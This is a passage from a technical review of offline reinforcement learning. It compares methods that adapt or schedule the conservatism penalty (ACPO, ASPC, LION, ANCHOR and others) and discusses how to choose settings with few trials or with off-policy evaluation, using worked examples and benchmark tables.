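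Across 17 tasks, the penalty raised the average score from 99 to 148 on small datasets of 100,000 steps, but made little difference on the full datasets (267 against 256). The penalised version also beat ordinary CQL on the small datasets, even though CQL trained on each task's rewards. It did worse than CQL on D4RL, and Jeen and colleagues attribute this to narrower data that need a more careful choice of α. They give no scores for the constant settings, so these results show the effect of the penalty but not of adapting it.

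### A floor on the likelihood of the policy's actions

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, control a different quantity. Their method, ACPO, requires the policy's actions to have at least a certain average log-likelihood under a model of the behaviour policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\kappa\log\pi(a|s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_b(a|s)\big]\ge\ell$$

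The *temperature* κ sets the size of an entropy bonus, and ℓ is the floor. Let α be the multiplier for the floor. (Han and colleagues write λ for this multiplier, α for the temperature and ε for the floor.) The same derivation as for the tilted policy gives

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a|s)^{\alpha/\kappa}\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\kappa\big)$$

At α = κ this is the tilted policy of a KL penalty. At α = 0 the recorded frequencies drop out. In training, however, ACPO imitates recorded actions with the weight

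$$w(s,a)=\exp\big(A(s,a)/\kappa\big)\,\pi_b(a|s)^{\alpha/\kappa-1}$$

At α = 0 this divides out each action's frequency but still gives no weight to actions outside the data, so it acts as a support constraint. When α is much larger than κ, frequency outweighs the critic and the method approaches imitation. In the three-action example with κ = 1:

| α | Type of constraint | Probability of A, B, C | Average log-likelihood | True value |
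|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | support | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | −4.04 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | between support and KL | 0.19, 0.34, 0.47 | −2.64 | 0.87 |
| 1 | KL | 0.41, 0.47, 0.12 | −1.27 | 1.35 |
| 2 | between KL and imitation | 0.68, 0.32, 0.003 | −0.65 | 1.31 |
| 5 | mostly imitation | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | −0.38 | 1.03 |

In the last row, raising the probabilities to a high power concentrates the policy on the most common action. Ordinary behaviour cloning would instead choose A 70% of the time.

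Han and colleagues prove that the average log-likelihood never falls as α rises, because its derivative with respect to α is the variance of log π_b under the policy, divided by κ. Dual descent can therefore search for the α that meets the floor.

A likelihood floor lets the policy drop recorded actions without penalty. If the data contain ten equally common actions, any policy that chooses only among them has an average log-likelihood of −2.30. A floor at that level lets the policy always take the best action, but a KL constraint would need a budget of 2.30 to allow the same policy.

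In the three-action state, the policy earned only 1.06 under the KL limit that just permits always choosing B, because it used the allowed divergence to choose C. With a likelihood floor of −1.24 and a negligible entropy bonus, the best-rated policy chooses B almost every time and earns about 2. This advantage depends on the level of the floor. With a floor of −2, the policy would choose C 23% of the time and earn 1.55.

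### Results for ACPO

Han and colleagues tested ACPO on 17 D4RL datasets with five training runs each. The table gives total scores:

| Tasks | CQL | TD3+BC | Best competitor | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, nine datasets | 698.4 | 677.4 | 798.3 (DTQL) | 802.7 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 317.4 | 163.8 | 450.8 (SWG) | 432.0 |
| Kitchen, two datasets | 100.8 | 0.8 | 134.6 (DTQL) | 136.5 |

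ACPO's lead over DTQL is half a point per dataset on the walking and running tasks, and its lead on the kitchen tasks is much smaller than the reported deviation of 21 points. On AntMaze, ACPO also scored below DTQL, which reached 444.8. SWG and DTQL both use diffusion models, and Han and colleagues suggest that diffusion methods are better at the long-range planning these mazes require.

The results are stronger on NeoRL2, a benchmark with seven tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. Its datasets are limited in size and coverage, and some actions have delayed effects. Over three runs, ACPO totalled 512.2, followed by TD3+BC with 448.6, behaviour cloning with 435.0 and CQL with 396.7. CQL's total was low largely because it scored 11.0 on a blood-glucose task where cloning scored 75.1 and ACPO 94.9. ACPO was best on four of the seven tasks. On SafetyHalfCheetah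 it scored 67.1, below both cloning (70.2) and the recorded behaviour (73.6).

To test the adaptation, the researchers switched off the dual update and fixed α at 0, κ and 100, with the same critic training throughout. These settings correspond to a support constraint, a KL penalty and near-imitation, respectively. ACPO did best across the six datasets they tried. But the three constants are widely spaced, and the researchers did not rerun training with α fixed at the level ACPO settled on, so a well-chosen constant between the tested values might have done as well.

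During training, α typically rose and then gradually fell. Han and colleagues attribute this to the critic, whose early estimates are unreliable, so the policy needs a strong constraint until they improve. But the update rule depends only on how likely the policy's actions are under the behaviour model, not on the critic's accuracy. An untrained policy picks actions that are improbable under that model. This alone would raise α early in training and let it fall once the policy had learned to resemble the data.

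### What the floor depends on

ACPO chooses the type and strength of the constraint automatically, but the user still sets the floor and the temperature. Han and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 on D4RL and 0.5 on NeoRL2. Their floors varied widely:

| Floor ℓ | D4RL | NeoRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | HalfCheetah, AntMaze | |
| −0.5 | | DMSD |
| −0.7 | Walker2d | |
| −1.0 | Kitchen | |
| −2.0 | | RandomFrictionHopper |
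| −5.0 | Hopper | Simglucose, Pipeline |
| −10.0 | | SafetyHalfCheetah, RocketRecovery, Fusion |

Each floor served all the datasets for its robot or group of tasks. But a floor is hard to carry over to a new problem, because the log-likelihood of a continuous action is a log-density, which depends on the units. Recording doses in micrograms instead of milligrams lowers every log-density by 6.9, while the KL divergence stays the same. The log-density also depends on the spread of the data. For a six-dimensional Gaussian behaviour policy, copying the data gives an average log-density of 5.3 if the standard deviation is 0.1 in each dimension and −4.4 if it is 0.5, so a floor of −5 would be loose in the first case and tight in the second.

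The floor also depends on the behaviour model giving a low likelihood to actions that are not in the data. Han and colleagues compared a Gaussian model with a conditional variational autoencoder, a more flexible neural network, on the nine walking and running datasets. Most results were similar, but the autoencoder did much worse on two Walker2d datasets. When they added noise to recorded actions, the Gaussian model gave the altered actions a much lower likelihood, while the autoencoder often still gave them a fairly high one. With such a model, the policy can choose actions that are not in the data and still meet the floor, so α does not rise to prevent this.

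## Setting the strength without a divergence target

Divergence budgets, value-gap thresholds and likelihood floors all require the user to choose a number that suits the dataset. Other methods adjust the penalty using a different signal, such as the progress of training, the current state or data collected after deployment. These methods replace α with settings of their own.

### Learning progress

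In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust TD3+BC's normally fixed constant during training. Their method, ASPC, updates the policy, calculates how a slightly different constant would have changed that update, and moves the constant in the direction that would have given a better result.

In the notation used here, this constant is an inverse temperature β that multiplies the normalised critic, with a default of 2.5. Let q(θ) be the critic's average estimate for the policy's actions, divided by the average size of Q, and let B(θ) be the average squared distance from the recorded actions. A policy update with step size η is then

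$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \eta\,\nabla\big[\beta\,q(\theta) - B(\theta)\big]$$

A separate loss scores the updated policy:

$$L(\tilde\theta) = -\beta\,q(\tilde\theta) + B(\tilde\theta) + (\Delta Q)^2 + (\Delta Q)^2\,B_{\max}\,\Delta B_{\max}$$

ΔQ is how much the update changes the critic's average estimate. B_max is the largest squared distance from any recorded action before the update, and ΔB_max is the largest change in that distance. At every tenth policy update, the program changes β to reduce this loss, counting only β's effect on the updated policy.

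A small increase in β moves the updated parameters by η∇q(θ) times the increase. By the chain rule, the first two terms of the loss therefore change β in proportion to

$$\big(\beta\,\nabla q(\tilde\theta) - \nabla B(\tilde\theta)\big)\cdot\nabla q(\theta)$$

if the average size of Q counts as a constant, as it does in TD3+BC. β rises if moving further towards high estimates would still improve the combined objective. The (ΔQ)² term lowers β after an update that raised the estimates, and the last term resists sudden changes in the distance from the data.

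If the policy is already optimal for the current β, all these effects vanish, because the combined gradient is zero and further updates change neither the estimates nor the distance. β could therefore stop at any value, and its final value depends on where it started and how training proceeded. In practice the critic keeps changing, so the policy never fully converges, and a decaying learning rate gradually stops β from changing.

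Tan and colleagues also give a condition under which an update cannot make the policy worse. Let c be the largest distance between the policy's action and the behaviour policy's in any state, and ΔB the largest change in the square of that distance. The change in expected return is at least (ΔQ − Φ)/(1 − γ), where

$$\Phi = \kappa\Big(3c^2 + 3c\sqrt{c^2+\Delta B} + \Delta B\Big)$$

The constant κ measures how sharply the Q-values and the next state respond to a change in the action. If ΔQ is at least Φ, the return does not fall.

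Ordinary updates will rarely meet this condition, because Φ is never below 6κc², however small the update. With κ = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, each update would have to raise the average value by at least 0.06, and a small gradient step usually raises it by much less. The constant part comes from a loose step in the proof, and the researchers drop it when they derive the last term of their loss. ASPC therefore doesn't enforce the condition, and they describe the loss as a smooth relaxation of it. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the learned critic, because ΔQ in the proof uses the current policy's true Q-function.

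The experiments are more persuasive. Tan and colleagues used one configuration of ASPC for 39 D4RL datasets, with four training runs on each. They also trained TD3+BC, using the same critic network, with β fixed at its default, fixed at the value ASPC ended on, or changed linearly from one to the other. ReBRAC extends TD3+BC, and its penalties had been tuned for each dataset.

| Tasks | Default β | Linear change | ASPC's final β | ASPC | ReBRAC, tuned |
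|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 18 datasets | 70.3 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 82.1 | 81.2 |
| Maze2d, 3 datasets | 61.9 | 103.3 | 133.2 | 147.2 | 96.7 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.7 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Adroit robot hand, 12 datasets | 49.9 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| All 39 datasets | 57.0 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 74.8 |

The three Maze2d datasets account for all of ASPC's lead over ReBRAC. On the other 36 datasets, ReBRAC averages 73.0 and ASPC 72.1. ASPC's result is still good for a method that isn't tuned for each dataset.

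Fixing β at its final value gives about 70% of the improvement over the default, so most of the benefit comes from finding a better level. Changing β during training adds another 6 points on average. The final value may not be the best constant, though, because β tends to rise during training, which leaves the constraint looser at the end than it was for most of the run. A search over constants would show how much of the 6 points depends on changing β during training. The results also vary between runs. The default setting with the same critic scored 28.7 on AntMaze in this comparison and 35.4 in another comparison in the paper.

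β moved in the expected direction. It was lower for expert data than for mediocre data from the same robot. It settled near 0.1 on expert data for the robot hand and rose above 10 on AntMaze, so the penalty ranged from ten times the average size of Q to less than a tenth of it. No single constant would have been close to both.

ASPC still needs a stable critic when it adapts β, so it adds a layer to the critic and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Without these changes, the critic's estimates often grew out of control as β changed. ASPC needs little extra computation, taking 107 minutes for a million training steps, compared with 97 for TD3+BC.

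The settings that replace α are the starting value of β, its learning rate and decay, and the relative weights of the loss terms. These settings may not suit every reward scale, because the published loss normalises q but not ΔQ. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the last two terms a hundred times larger and leaves the others unchanged.

Tan and colleagues also adapted the coefficients of three other methods on nine walking and running datasets. The average score rose by 7.8% for CQL, 2.5% for implicit Q-learning and 2.6% for a diffusion method. These gains are much smaller than for TD3+BC, and the researchers suggest that each algorithm may need its own version of the update.

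### The state

A single coefficient applies the same pressure in well-covered and poorly covered states. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, replace it with a small neural network that outputs a coefficient α(s) for each state. For TD3+BC, they train this network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(n^2\delta^2 - (a-\pi(s))^2\big)\,\alpha(s)\Big]$$

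where δ = 0.1. If the policy's action is within nδ of the recorded one, the bracket is positive and training lowers α(s). If it is further away, training raises α(s). The output stays between zero and 1.5 times the original method's coefficient. For CQL, the network compares the probability density of the recorded action under the policy with the density n standard deviations from the policy's mean.

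This is dual descent for each state, so the method still has a distance limit. The limit starts small and widens on a linear schedule until the recorded actions are within it on average. The user chooses the initial and final values of n instead of α.

For a policy that outputs a single action, the rule can also tighten the constraint where the recorded actions vary most. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the recorded actions in some state have a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a policy that outputs their average has a mean squared distance of 0.25 from them, so α(s) keeps rising until n reaches 5. If the standard deviation were 0.05, n = 0.5 would be enough. Cai and colleagues' state weights instead apply a heavier penalty where the recorded actions vary little.

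Luo and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the penalty only to good actions. For most datasets, they select trajectories whose return exceeds a threshold. For data recorded while a controller was learning, they instead select actions that a separately trained critic rates above the value of the state, because the best trajectories cover too few states and using them alone made training unstable.

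| Tasks | TD3+BC | With selective α(s) | CQL | With selective α(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, average of 12 | 83.4 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| AntMaze, average of 6 | 22.0 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 67.8 |

The largest gains on the walking and running tasks came from mediocre data. TD3+BC, for example, improved from 58.7 to 101.6 on Hopper data from a half-trained controller. Its scores barely changed with expert data.

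These gains don't all come from the coefficients. The new versions also add layer normalisation to the critic, which standard TD3+BC lacks, and the new CQL version adds an imitation term on AntMaze. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, TD3+BC with a deeper, normalised critic and the default constant scored 28.7 or 35.4 on the same mazes, compared with 22.0 here.

Luo and colleagues also tested a fixed coefficient. They report that it confined the policy to a narrow region around the selected data and limited how much the policy could improve on them, while the policy did better with adaptive coefficients. But α(s) changes over time as well as between states, so this test doesn't isolate the benefit of treating states differently. That would require a comparison with a single coefficient that also adapts over time.

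Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate the coefficient from how unfamiliar the policy's action is. Before offline training, they fit a *Morse neural network* to the dataset, which gives each state-action pair a score M between 0 and 1, with high scores for pairs that resemble the data. The network learns this by raising the scores of recorded actions and lowering those of random actions.

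The simplest rule would be α(s,a) = α₀(1 − M), where α₀ is the largest permitted coefficient. Most scores were high during training, so this made the penalty too weak and barely distinguished between actions. The researchers therefore use a nonlinear rule. With the minus sign needed to match the behaviour they describe, it is

$$\alpha(s,a) = \alpha_0\,(1-M)^{\sigma}\,e^{-M/(b\mu)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the dataset, and b controls the slope. If μ = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and b = 1, an action with a score of 0.9 gets a coefficient of 0.29α₀ instead of 0.1α₀. An action with a score of 0 gets α₀ under both rules. The user now chooses α₀ and b, and depends on the network to recognise unfamiliar actions.

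The two state-based methods can move α in opposite directions for the same policy. Suppose a policy always gives 2 mg, while the physicians gave 2 mg to 70% of patients and 8 mg to the rest. Luo and colleagues' network, if applied to all the data, raises α at the 8 mg records because the policy's dose is far from 8 mg. Zhou and colleagues' rule lowers α because 2 mg is common in the data. The two directions of KL divergence differ in a similar way.

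Zhou and colleagues' full method, CQ2L, builds on CQL. It averaged 91.4 on nine walking and running datasets, where CQL averaged 79.1, and 75.8 on AntMaze, where CQL averaged 49.0. But CQ2L also used 90,000 comparisons of which of two actions is better, supplied by an oracle. This oracle was the critic of a stronger policy trained partly by interaction, so CQ2L's scores do not come from the fixed dataset alone.

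In an ablation on four tasks, the researchers removed, one at a time, the adaptive coefficient and the rule for choosing questions. They credit the adaptive coefficient with the gains on the walking and running tasks, where rewards are frequent. On the mazes, they emphasise the choice of questions, which kept the preferred actions close to the data. The case for an adaptive coefficient is therefore weaker on tasks with rare rewards.

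### Training time

The simplest alternative is to set a schedule for α in advance. CPED (Zhang et al., 2023) lowers α in steps, with one schedule for the walking and running tasks and another for AntMaze. The user then has to choose the value of α at each step and the timing of the steps, instead of a single α.

CPED also has a threshold for how probable the policy's actions should be under a model of the data. The threshold is set to the average for the current batch. Under dual descent, it would determine α. With a scheduled α and a linear penalty, it only adds a constant to the policy's objective, so it doesn't affect the update.

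CPED totalled 791.7 on nine walking and running datasets, against 677.4 for TD3+BC, though the two methods also model behaviour differently. CPED did worse than TD3+BC on two of the three datasets that mix half-trained and expert behaviour, scoring 85.4 against 90.7 on HalfCheetah and 95.3 against 98.0 on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues explain that expert data need tight control. A schedule that relaxes at the same time for every dataset cannot provide that control.

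ASPC and the widening limit in Luo and colleagues' method also tend to relax the constraint as training continues. A strong constraint early on helps with errors that more training can correct, but some errors remain because the data contain too few examples. In the three-action example, if the critic always overrates C, a schedule that ends at α = 0.5 leaves the policy earning 0.72, however strong the constraint was at first. The final strength and the stopping time therefore matter as much as the initial strength.

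Another approach keeps α fixed and moves the reference policy, as in Liu and colleagues' SelfBC and Hu and colleagues' iteratively refined regularisation. The penalty then limits how quickly the policy moves rather than how far it can go.

Suppose the critic stays fixed in the three-action example and each round tilts the previous policy with α = 10. Each round changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.01. After seven rounds the policy earns 1.37, close to the best that any KL penalty allows. After twenty rounds it matches the policy from a single tilt with α = 0.5, which chooses C 59% of the time and earns 0.72.

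SelfBC's reference, a slowly updated copy of the learned policy, has the same weakness. Suppose the critic's estimate rises with the action at a constant slope g, and the squared-distance penalty has weight w. The policy settles g/(2w) above its reference. If this gap is 0.05 and the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the policy at each update, both advance by 0.00025 per update, or 1.0 after 4,000 updates. They stop only when the critic's slope changes, the action reaches its limit or training ends.

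A second penalty that stays attached to the original data does limit the total drift, and Hu and colleagues needed one in practice. Let α₁ be the weight on the KL divergence from the moving reference and α₀ the weight on the divergence from the behaviour policy. With the critic fixed, the process stops changing when the policy equals its reference, which happens at

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\alpha_0\big)$$

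The final distance from the data depends on α₀, as with an ordinary KL penalty, and not on α₁, which affects how fast the policy reaches that distance. Without the second penalty, the user controls the total drift by setting how fast the reference moves and how many updates to run.

### The user

LION, by Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the choice until the policy is in use. Most methods train a separate policy for each coefficient. LION trains a single policy that receives the trade-off λ as an extra input alongside the state. During training, the program draws many values of λ between 0 and 1, and for each one it maximises

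$$\lambda\times\text{predicted return} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\times\text{distance from the behaviour policy}$$

λ replaces α, and the operator of a machine can change it without retraining the policy. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the data, and at λ = 1 it maximizes only the predicted return. The operator can start near 0, where the machine's behaviour is familiar, and increase λ gradually.

If the distance is KL divergence and the return is the critic's estimate, λ corresponds to α = (1 − λ)/λ. In the three-action example, raising λ from 0 to 0.4 would increase the average reward from 1.28 to 1.37. The average would then fall to 1.35 at λ = 0.5, 0.72 at λ = 0.67, and zero at λ = 1.

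It takes about 300 decisions at each setting for the initial improvement, the difference between 1.28 and 1.37, to reach two standard errors. Even if each action always gives the same reward, outcomes vary because the policy chooses at random. The collapse at higher settings is much easier to notice, but by then the policy has already made bad decisions. LION therefore suits a process in which an expert can recognise trouble early and return to a safer setting with little loss.

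Because an expert's time is expensive, the same researchers later added AutoLION, an autopilot that searches for λ automatically (*Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, 2023). This reduces the expert's work, but the quality of the setting it finds is limited by the signal used to compare settings. Predicted returns inherit the errors of the offline models, while measured returns require running the policy in the environment.

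### New data

If the policy can keep learning after offline training, the best penalty may differ between the two stages. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ANCHOR* by training a policy with CQL on fixed data and then online for 400,000 steps. They measured the fall in success during the first 100,000 online steps and the average success over the last 50,000.

On four tasks, they compared keeping CQL's penalty during practice with removing it, while the policy learned only from new experience. Removing the penalty gave similar or better final performance on every task. In a separate test, keeping the penalty but removing the original dataset often made the success rate fall sharply at the start of practice. The exception was a door-opening task on which the policy rarely succeeded to begin with.

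CQL's penalty lowers the values of actions the policy chooses now, relative to actions already in the data. During practice those data consist of the policy's own earlier behaviour, so the penalty favours what the policy used to do over what it has just learned, which may explain why the penalty becomes a burden. Before practice, it protects against high estimates that no experience can correct. Cho and colleagues assume this benefit, since their comparisons begin after offline training. The evidence for it comes from the original CQL experiments, in which critics without the penalty greatly overestimated the values of their policies.

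Their method, ANCHOR, moves most of the restraint from the critic to the policy. The policy maximises the critic's estimate minus a KL penalty for leaving the pretrained policy, with weight

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{start}}\,\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T},\,0\Big)$$

after t steps of practice. The penalty reaches zero after T steps. A small CQL penalty remains in the critic throughout. The user therefore chooses the initial weight, the length of the anchored period and the remaining CQL coefficient.

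If α declines linearly, most of the policy's movement away from the data happens near the end. Suppose the pretrained policy matches the data in the three-action example, the critic stays fixed and α starts at 10. After 85% of the decline, α is 1.5 and the KL divergence is only 0.10. After 95%, α is 0.5 and the divergence is 2.21. With new data, however, the critic can correct its error before then. Even at α = 10, the policy chooses C about 1.3% of the time, or 130 times in 10,000 visits, which should be enough for the critic to learn that C is worth nothing.

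Cho and colleagues compared the declining penalty with a constant one and with no penalty on three tasks. The constant penalty reduced the early collapse but could limit final performance. Without a KL penalty, the policy adapted freely but lost much of its initial skill. The declining penalty avoided both problems most consistently. Across the six main tasks, ANCHOR had the best average final success.

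In one experiment, restraining only the critic, by penalising changes in its relative ratings of actions, made it change more slowly but didn't stop the collapse. Collecting data with the pretrained policy before making any updates didn't reliably prevent the collapse either.

The anchor is only useful if the pretrained policy has something worth preserving. On a pen-turning task and a kitchen task, ANCHOR prevented much more of the early loss when the policy began with a high success rate. On a large maze with rare rewards, it failed to improve on the pretrained policy. The paper's theory includes a bound on total regret, the reward lost compared with an optimal policy:

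$$\text{regret} \;\le\; T_1\,\Delta_{\text{off}} + C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t} + \text{regret after the anchor is removed}$$

T₁ is the length of the anchored period, Δ_off is the pretrained policy's shortfall, δ_t is the permitted divergence at step t, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. Anchoring for 1,000 steps adds at most 100 to the first term if the shortfall is 0.1, and at most 500 if it is 0.5. The bound explains why a weak policy needs a shorter anchor, but it doesn't prove that anchoring helps, because it doesn't show how much anchoring reduces later regret.

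Luo and colleagues relax the constraint in another way, through their state coefficients. They stop training the coefficient network when practice begins and scale its output linearly to zero. Over 250,000 steps of practice, their version of CQL improved from an average score of 94.9 to 106.5 on the 12 walking and running datasets, while ordinary CQL improved from 85.9 to 89.0.

Their results also support Cho and colleagues' finding about the original data, at least on hard tasks. On AntMaze, the TD3+BC version's average rose from 46.0 to 64.9 when the original data was available during practice, but fell to 33.2 when it wasn't. On the walking and running tasks, this version improved even without the original data.

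Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that offline training should be different when the policy may learn more later. If training makes an unfamiliar action almost impossible, the policy may never discover that the action is good. They propose training *adaptive policy priors*, which are policies that remember what has happened since deployment, try uncertain actions and correct their mistakes. Such a policy can sometimes adapt through memory alone, without updating its parameters.

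An example shows why the amount of future experience matters. Suppose B is known to be worth 2, while C has a 10% chance of being worth 4 and is otherwise worth 0. Trying C once loses 1.6 on average compared with choosing B. If C turns out to be good, each later visit gains 2, so the expected gain is 0.2 per later visit. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if the same state will come up more than eight times afterward. This calculation counts all losses equally, which would be inappropriate if a bad action could injure a patient.

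Ni and colleagues suggest keeping several possible models of the environment that all fit the data, and training a policy to perform well on average across them. The policy can then take an unfamiliar action when the information it provides is useful, instead of treating every unfamiliar action as bad. They argue for this approach but don't compare it experimentally with others. They cite earlier demonstrations in bandit-like problems, and note that exact calculations over all possible environments are usually intractable.

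They accept that "some degree of conservatism may still be necessary", and that it can be adjusted at test time, as in LION. They also acknowledge that relaxing explicit conservatism brings back the critic's overestimates. Planning over long simulated futures may reduce these errors, but keeping uncertain actions available without overvaluing them remains an open problem.

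## Choosing the target without trying policies out

Automatic tuning finds the coefficient that matches a target, but someone still has to choose the target. A KL budget doesn't change with the reward scale, so it is easier to carry over to a new task than α, as TRQAM's results with a single budget showed.

The right budget still depends on the critic's errors. In the three-action example it is about 0.13, but it would be 4.61 if C were really worth 4, as the critic estimates. Only more examples of C could show which budget is right.

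### Tuning in the simulator

Researchers usually avoid this problem by running the trained policies in a simulator and keeping the settings that score best. For their BRAC experiments, Wu and colleagues had to train at least 150 policies for each variant on each robot, because they tried 30 combinations of settings on each of five datasets. They concluded that good settings may matter more than any of the design choices they compared.

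ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC, has one penalty coefficient for the policy and another for the critic. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) tuned both on four training runs and reported results from ten new ones. This guards against lucky runs but still relies on the simulator. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) lists the ranges as 0.0005 to 1 for the policy's coefficient, which spans a factor of 2,000, and 0 to 0.1 for the critic's. The policy's coefficient is a multiple of the average size of Q, like the 0.4 that TD3+BC uses by default.

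The critic's coefficient matters much less than the policy's. Setting it to zero lowered ReBRAC's average score from 72.2 to 71.5, while removing the policy's penalty lowered it to 11.4. A user who can't test policies could reasonably omit the critic's penalty and have one fewer coefficient to choose.

The settings for Flow Q-learning (FQL) in the TRQAM comparison came from the same kind of search.

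Jackson and colleagues object that many papers report such results as purely offline, although the tuning involved an unstated number of trials in the environment. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range of settings that stays the same for every dataset, so a paper that picks a new range for each dataset proposes a new method each time.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, also see tuning for each dataset as an obstacle to practical use. Their method, TD3-BST, uses a model of uncertainty to keep the policy near the data and needs no such tuning. ASPC also uses one configuration throughout. But researchers learn that a configuration works across a benchmark by running the policies it produces there, and a new task may differ from every task in the benchmark.

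Tarasov and colleagues' results for TD3+BC show what a shared setting costs. The table compares the expected score of a coefficient picked at random from their search with the scores of the published default and a tuned coefficient:

| Tasks | Random coefficient | Default | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 49.8 | 63.4 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze | 6.9 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Adroit robot hand | 23.6 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

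The default is far better than a random choice. It nearly matches the tuned coefficient on the robot hand but scores eight or nine points lower on the other tasks. A user with a simulator for a similar task could find a default in the simulator and use it for their own task.

### A small number of trials

Some users can test a few policies but not hundreds. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting the score that a user could expect after testing b policies and keeping the best. If N trained policies have scores V₁ ≤ … ≤ V_N, the expected best of b random draws is

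$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\Big(\frac{i}{N}\Big)^b-\Big(\frac{i-1}{N}\Big)^b\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the policy ranked i is the best one drawn, if the same policy can be drawn more than once. (The published formula also divides by N, which must be a mistake, since the result for b = 1 should be the average score.) For three policies that score 20, 60 and 80, the expected result is 53 with one trial, 67 with two and 73 with three.

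The number of trials can change which algorithm looks best. On data for the Hopper robot, CQL had an expected return of 1,773 with one trial, 2,161 with four and 2,832 with 30. Behaviour cloning, which had only three settings to try, had an expected return of 1,794 with one trial and 2,179 with three. Cloning was therefore the better choice for anyone who could test no more than four policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC equally large searches on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control, and cloning remained competitive when there were few trials.

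Tarasov and colleagues made the same calculation for ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL):

| Tasks | Method | 1 policy | 2 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Adroit robot hand | IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
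| | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

With one trial instead of ten, ReBRAC loses 12 to 15 points. IQL loses only one point on the robot hand, so it is the safer choice there for a user who gets only one trial. These figures are for settings chosen at random from ranges the researchers already knew to be sensible, so someone who doesn't know the right range could do worse.

The calculation also assumes that one trial reveals a policy's average return. Jackson and colleagues drop this assumption and count episodes instead of policies. They train 20 policies with random settings, repeatedly draw eight of them, and let a standard bandit algorithm choose which of the eight to run in each episode. None of the ten algorithms they tested did consistently well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was the best at some number of episodes on five datasets, and IQL on four.

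On Hopper data from a half-trained controller, more testing sometimes made the choice worse. Some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. Suppose one policy always returns 90, while three others return 100 in half their episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 70. A user who picks one policy at random can expect an average return of 75. A user who runs each policy once and keeps the one with the highest return will choose one of those three seven times out of eight, which lowers the expected return to 72.5.

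Episodes spent comparing policies also can't be used to improve them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a small budget between the two by forecasting each policy's progress from its recent test results. This worked better than committing to one policy at the start or giving every policy an equal share.

All these calculations measure only the policy the user finally keeps and leave out any harm the others do during testing. A hospital, for example, could not ignore the harm from testing nine bad dosing policies before finding a good one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this omission limits their measure in risky applications.

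### Off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common method, holds the policy fixed, trains a new critic for it and averages that critic's estimates over the starting states. Holding the policy fixed prevents it from shifting towards actions whose values the new critic overestimates.

Training the second critic on separate trajectories also removes some of the bias from the first. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, the first critic's highest estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. If the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for that same action will average 0.

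Errors from missing data remain, because both critics must extrapolate and similar networks may make similar mistakes. The evaluation is therefore least reliable for policies far from the data, which are the ones a user most needs to check before loosening the constraint.

Importance weighting needs no critic. It gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would be more likely than the behaviour policy to produce. But if the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes only half the time at each step, only about one recorded trajectory in a million will match the new policy for 20 steps.

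Another option is to test policies in a model of the environment learned from the same data. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) does this to choose settings for programs that will later learn by interaction. Its model predicts what happens next from the most similar recorded transitions. If a policy moves away from the data, the model would have to base its predictions on situations unlike the policy's own, so this kind of model is also least accurate for policies trained with the loosest constraints.

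Evaluation methods also have their own settings. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), the best value of one such setting varied between environments, and choosing it offline was another selection problem.

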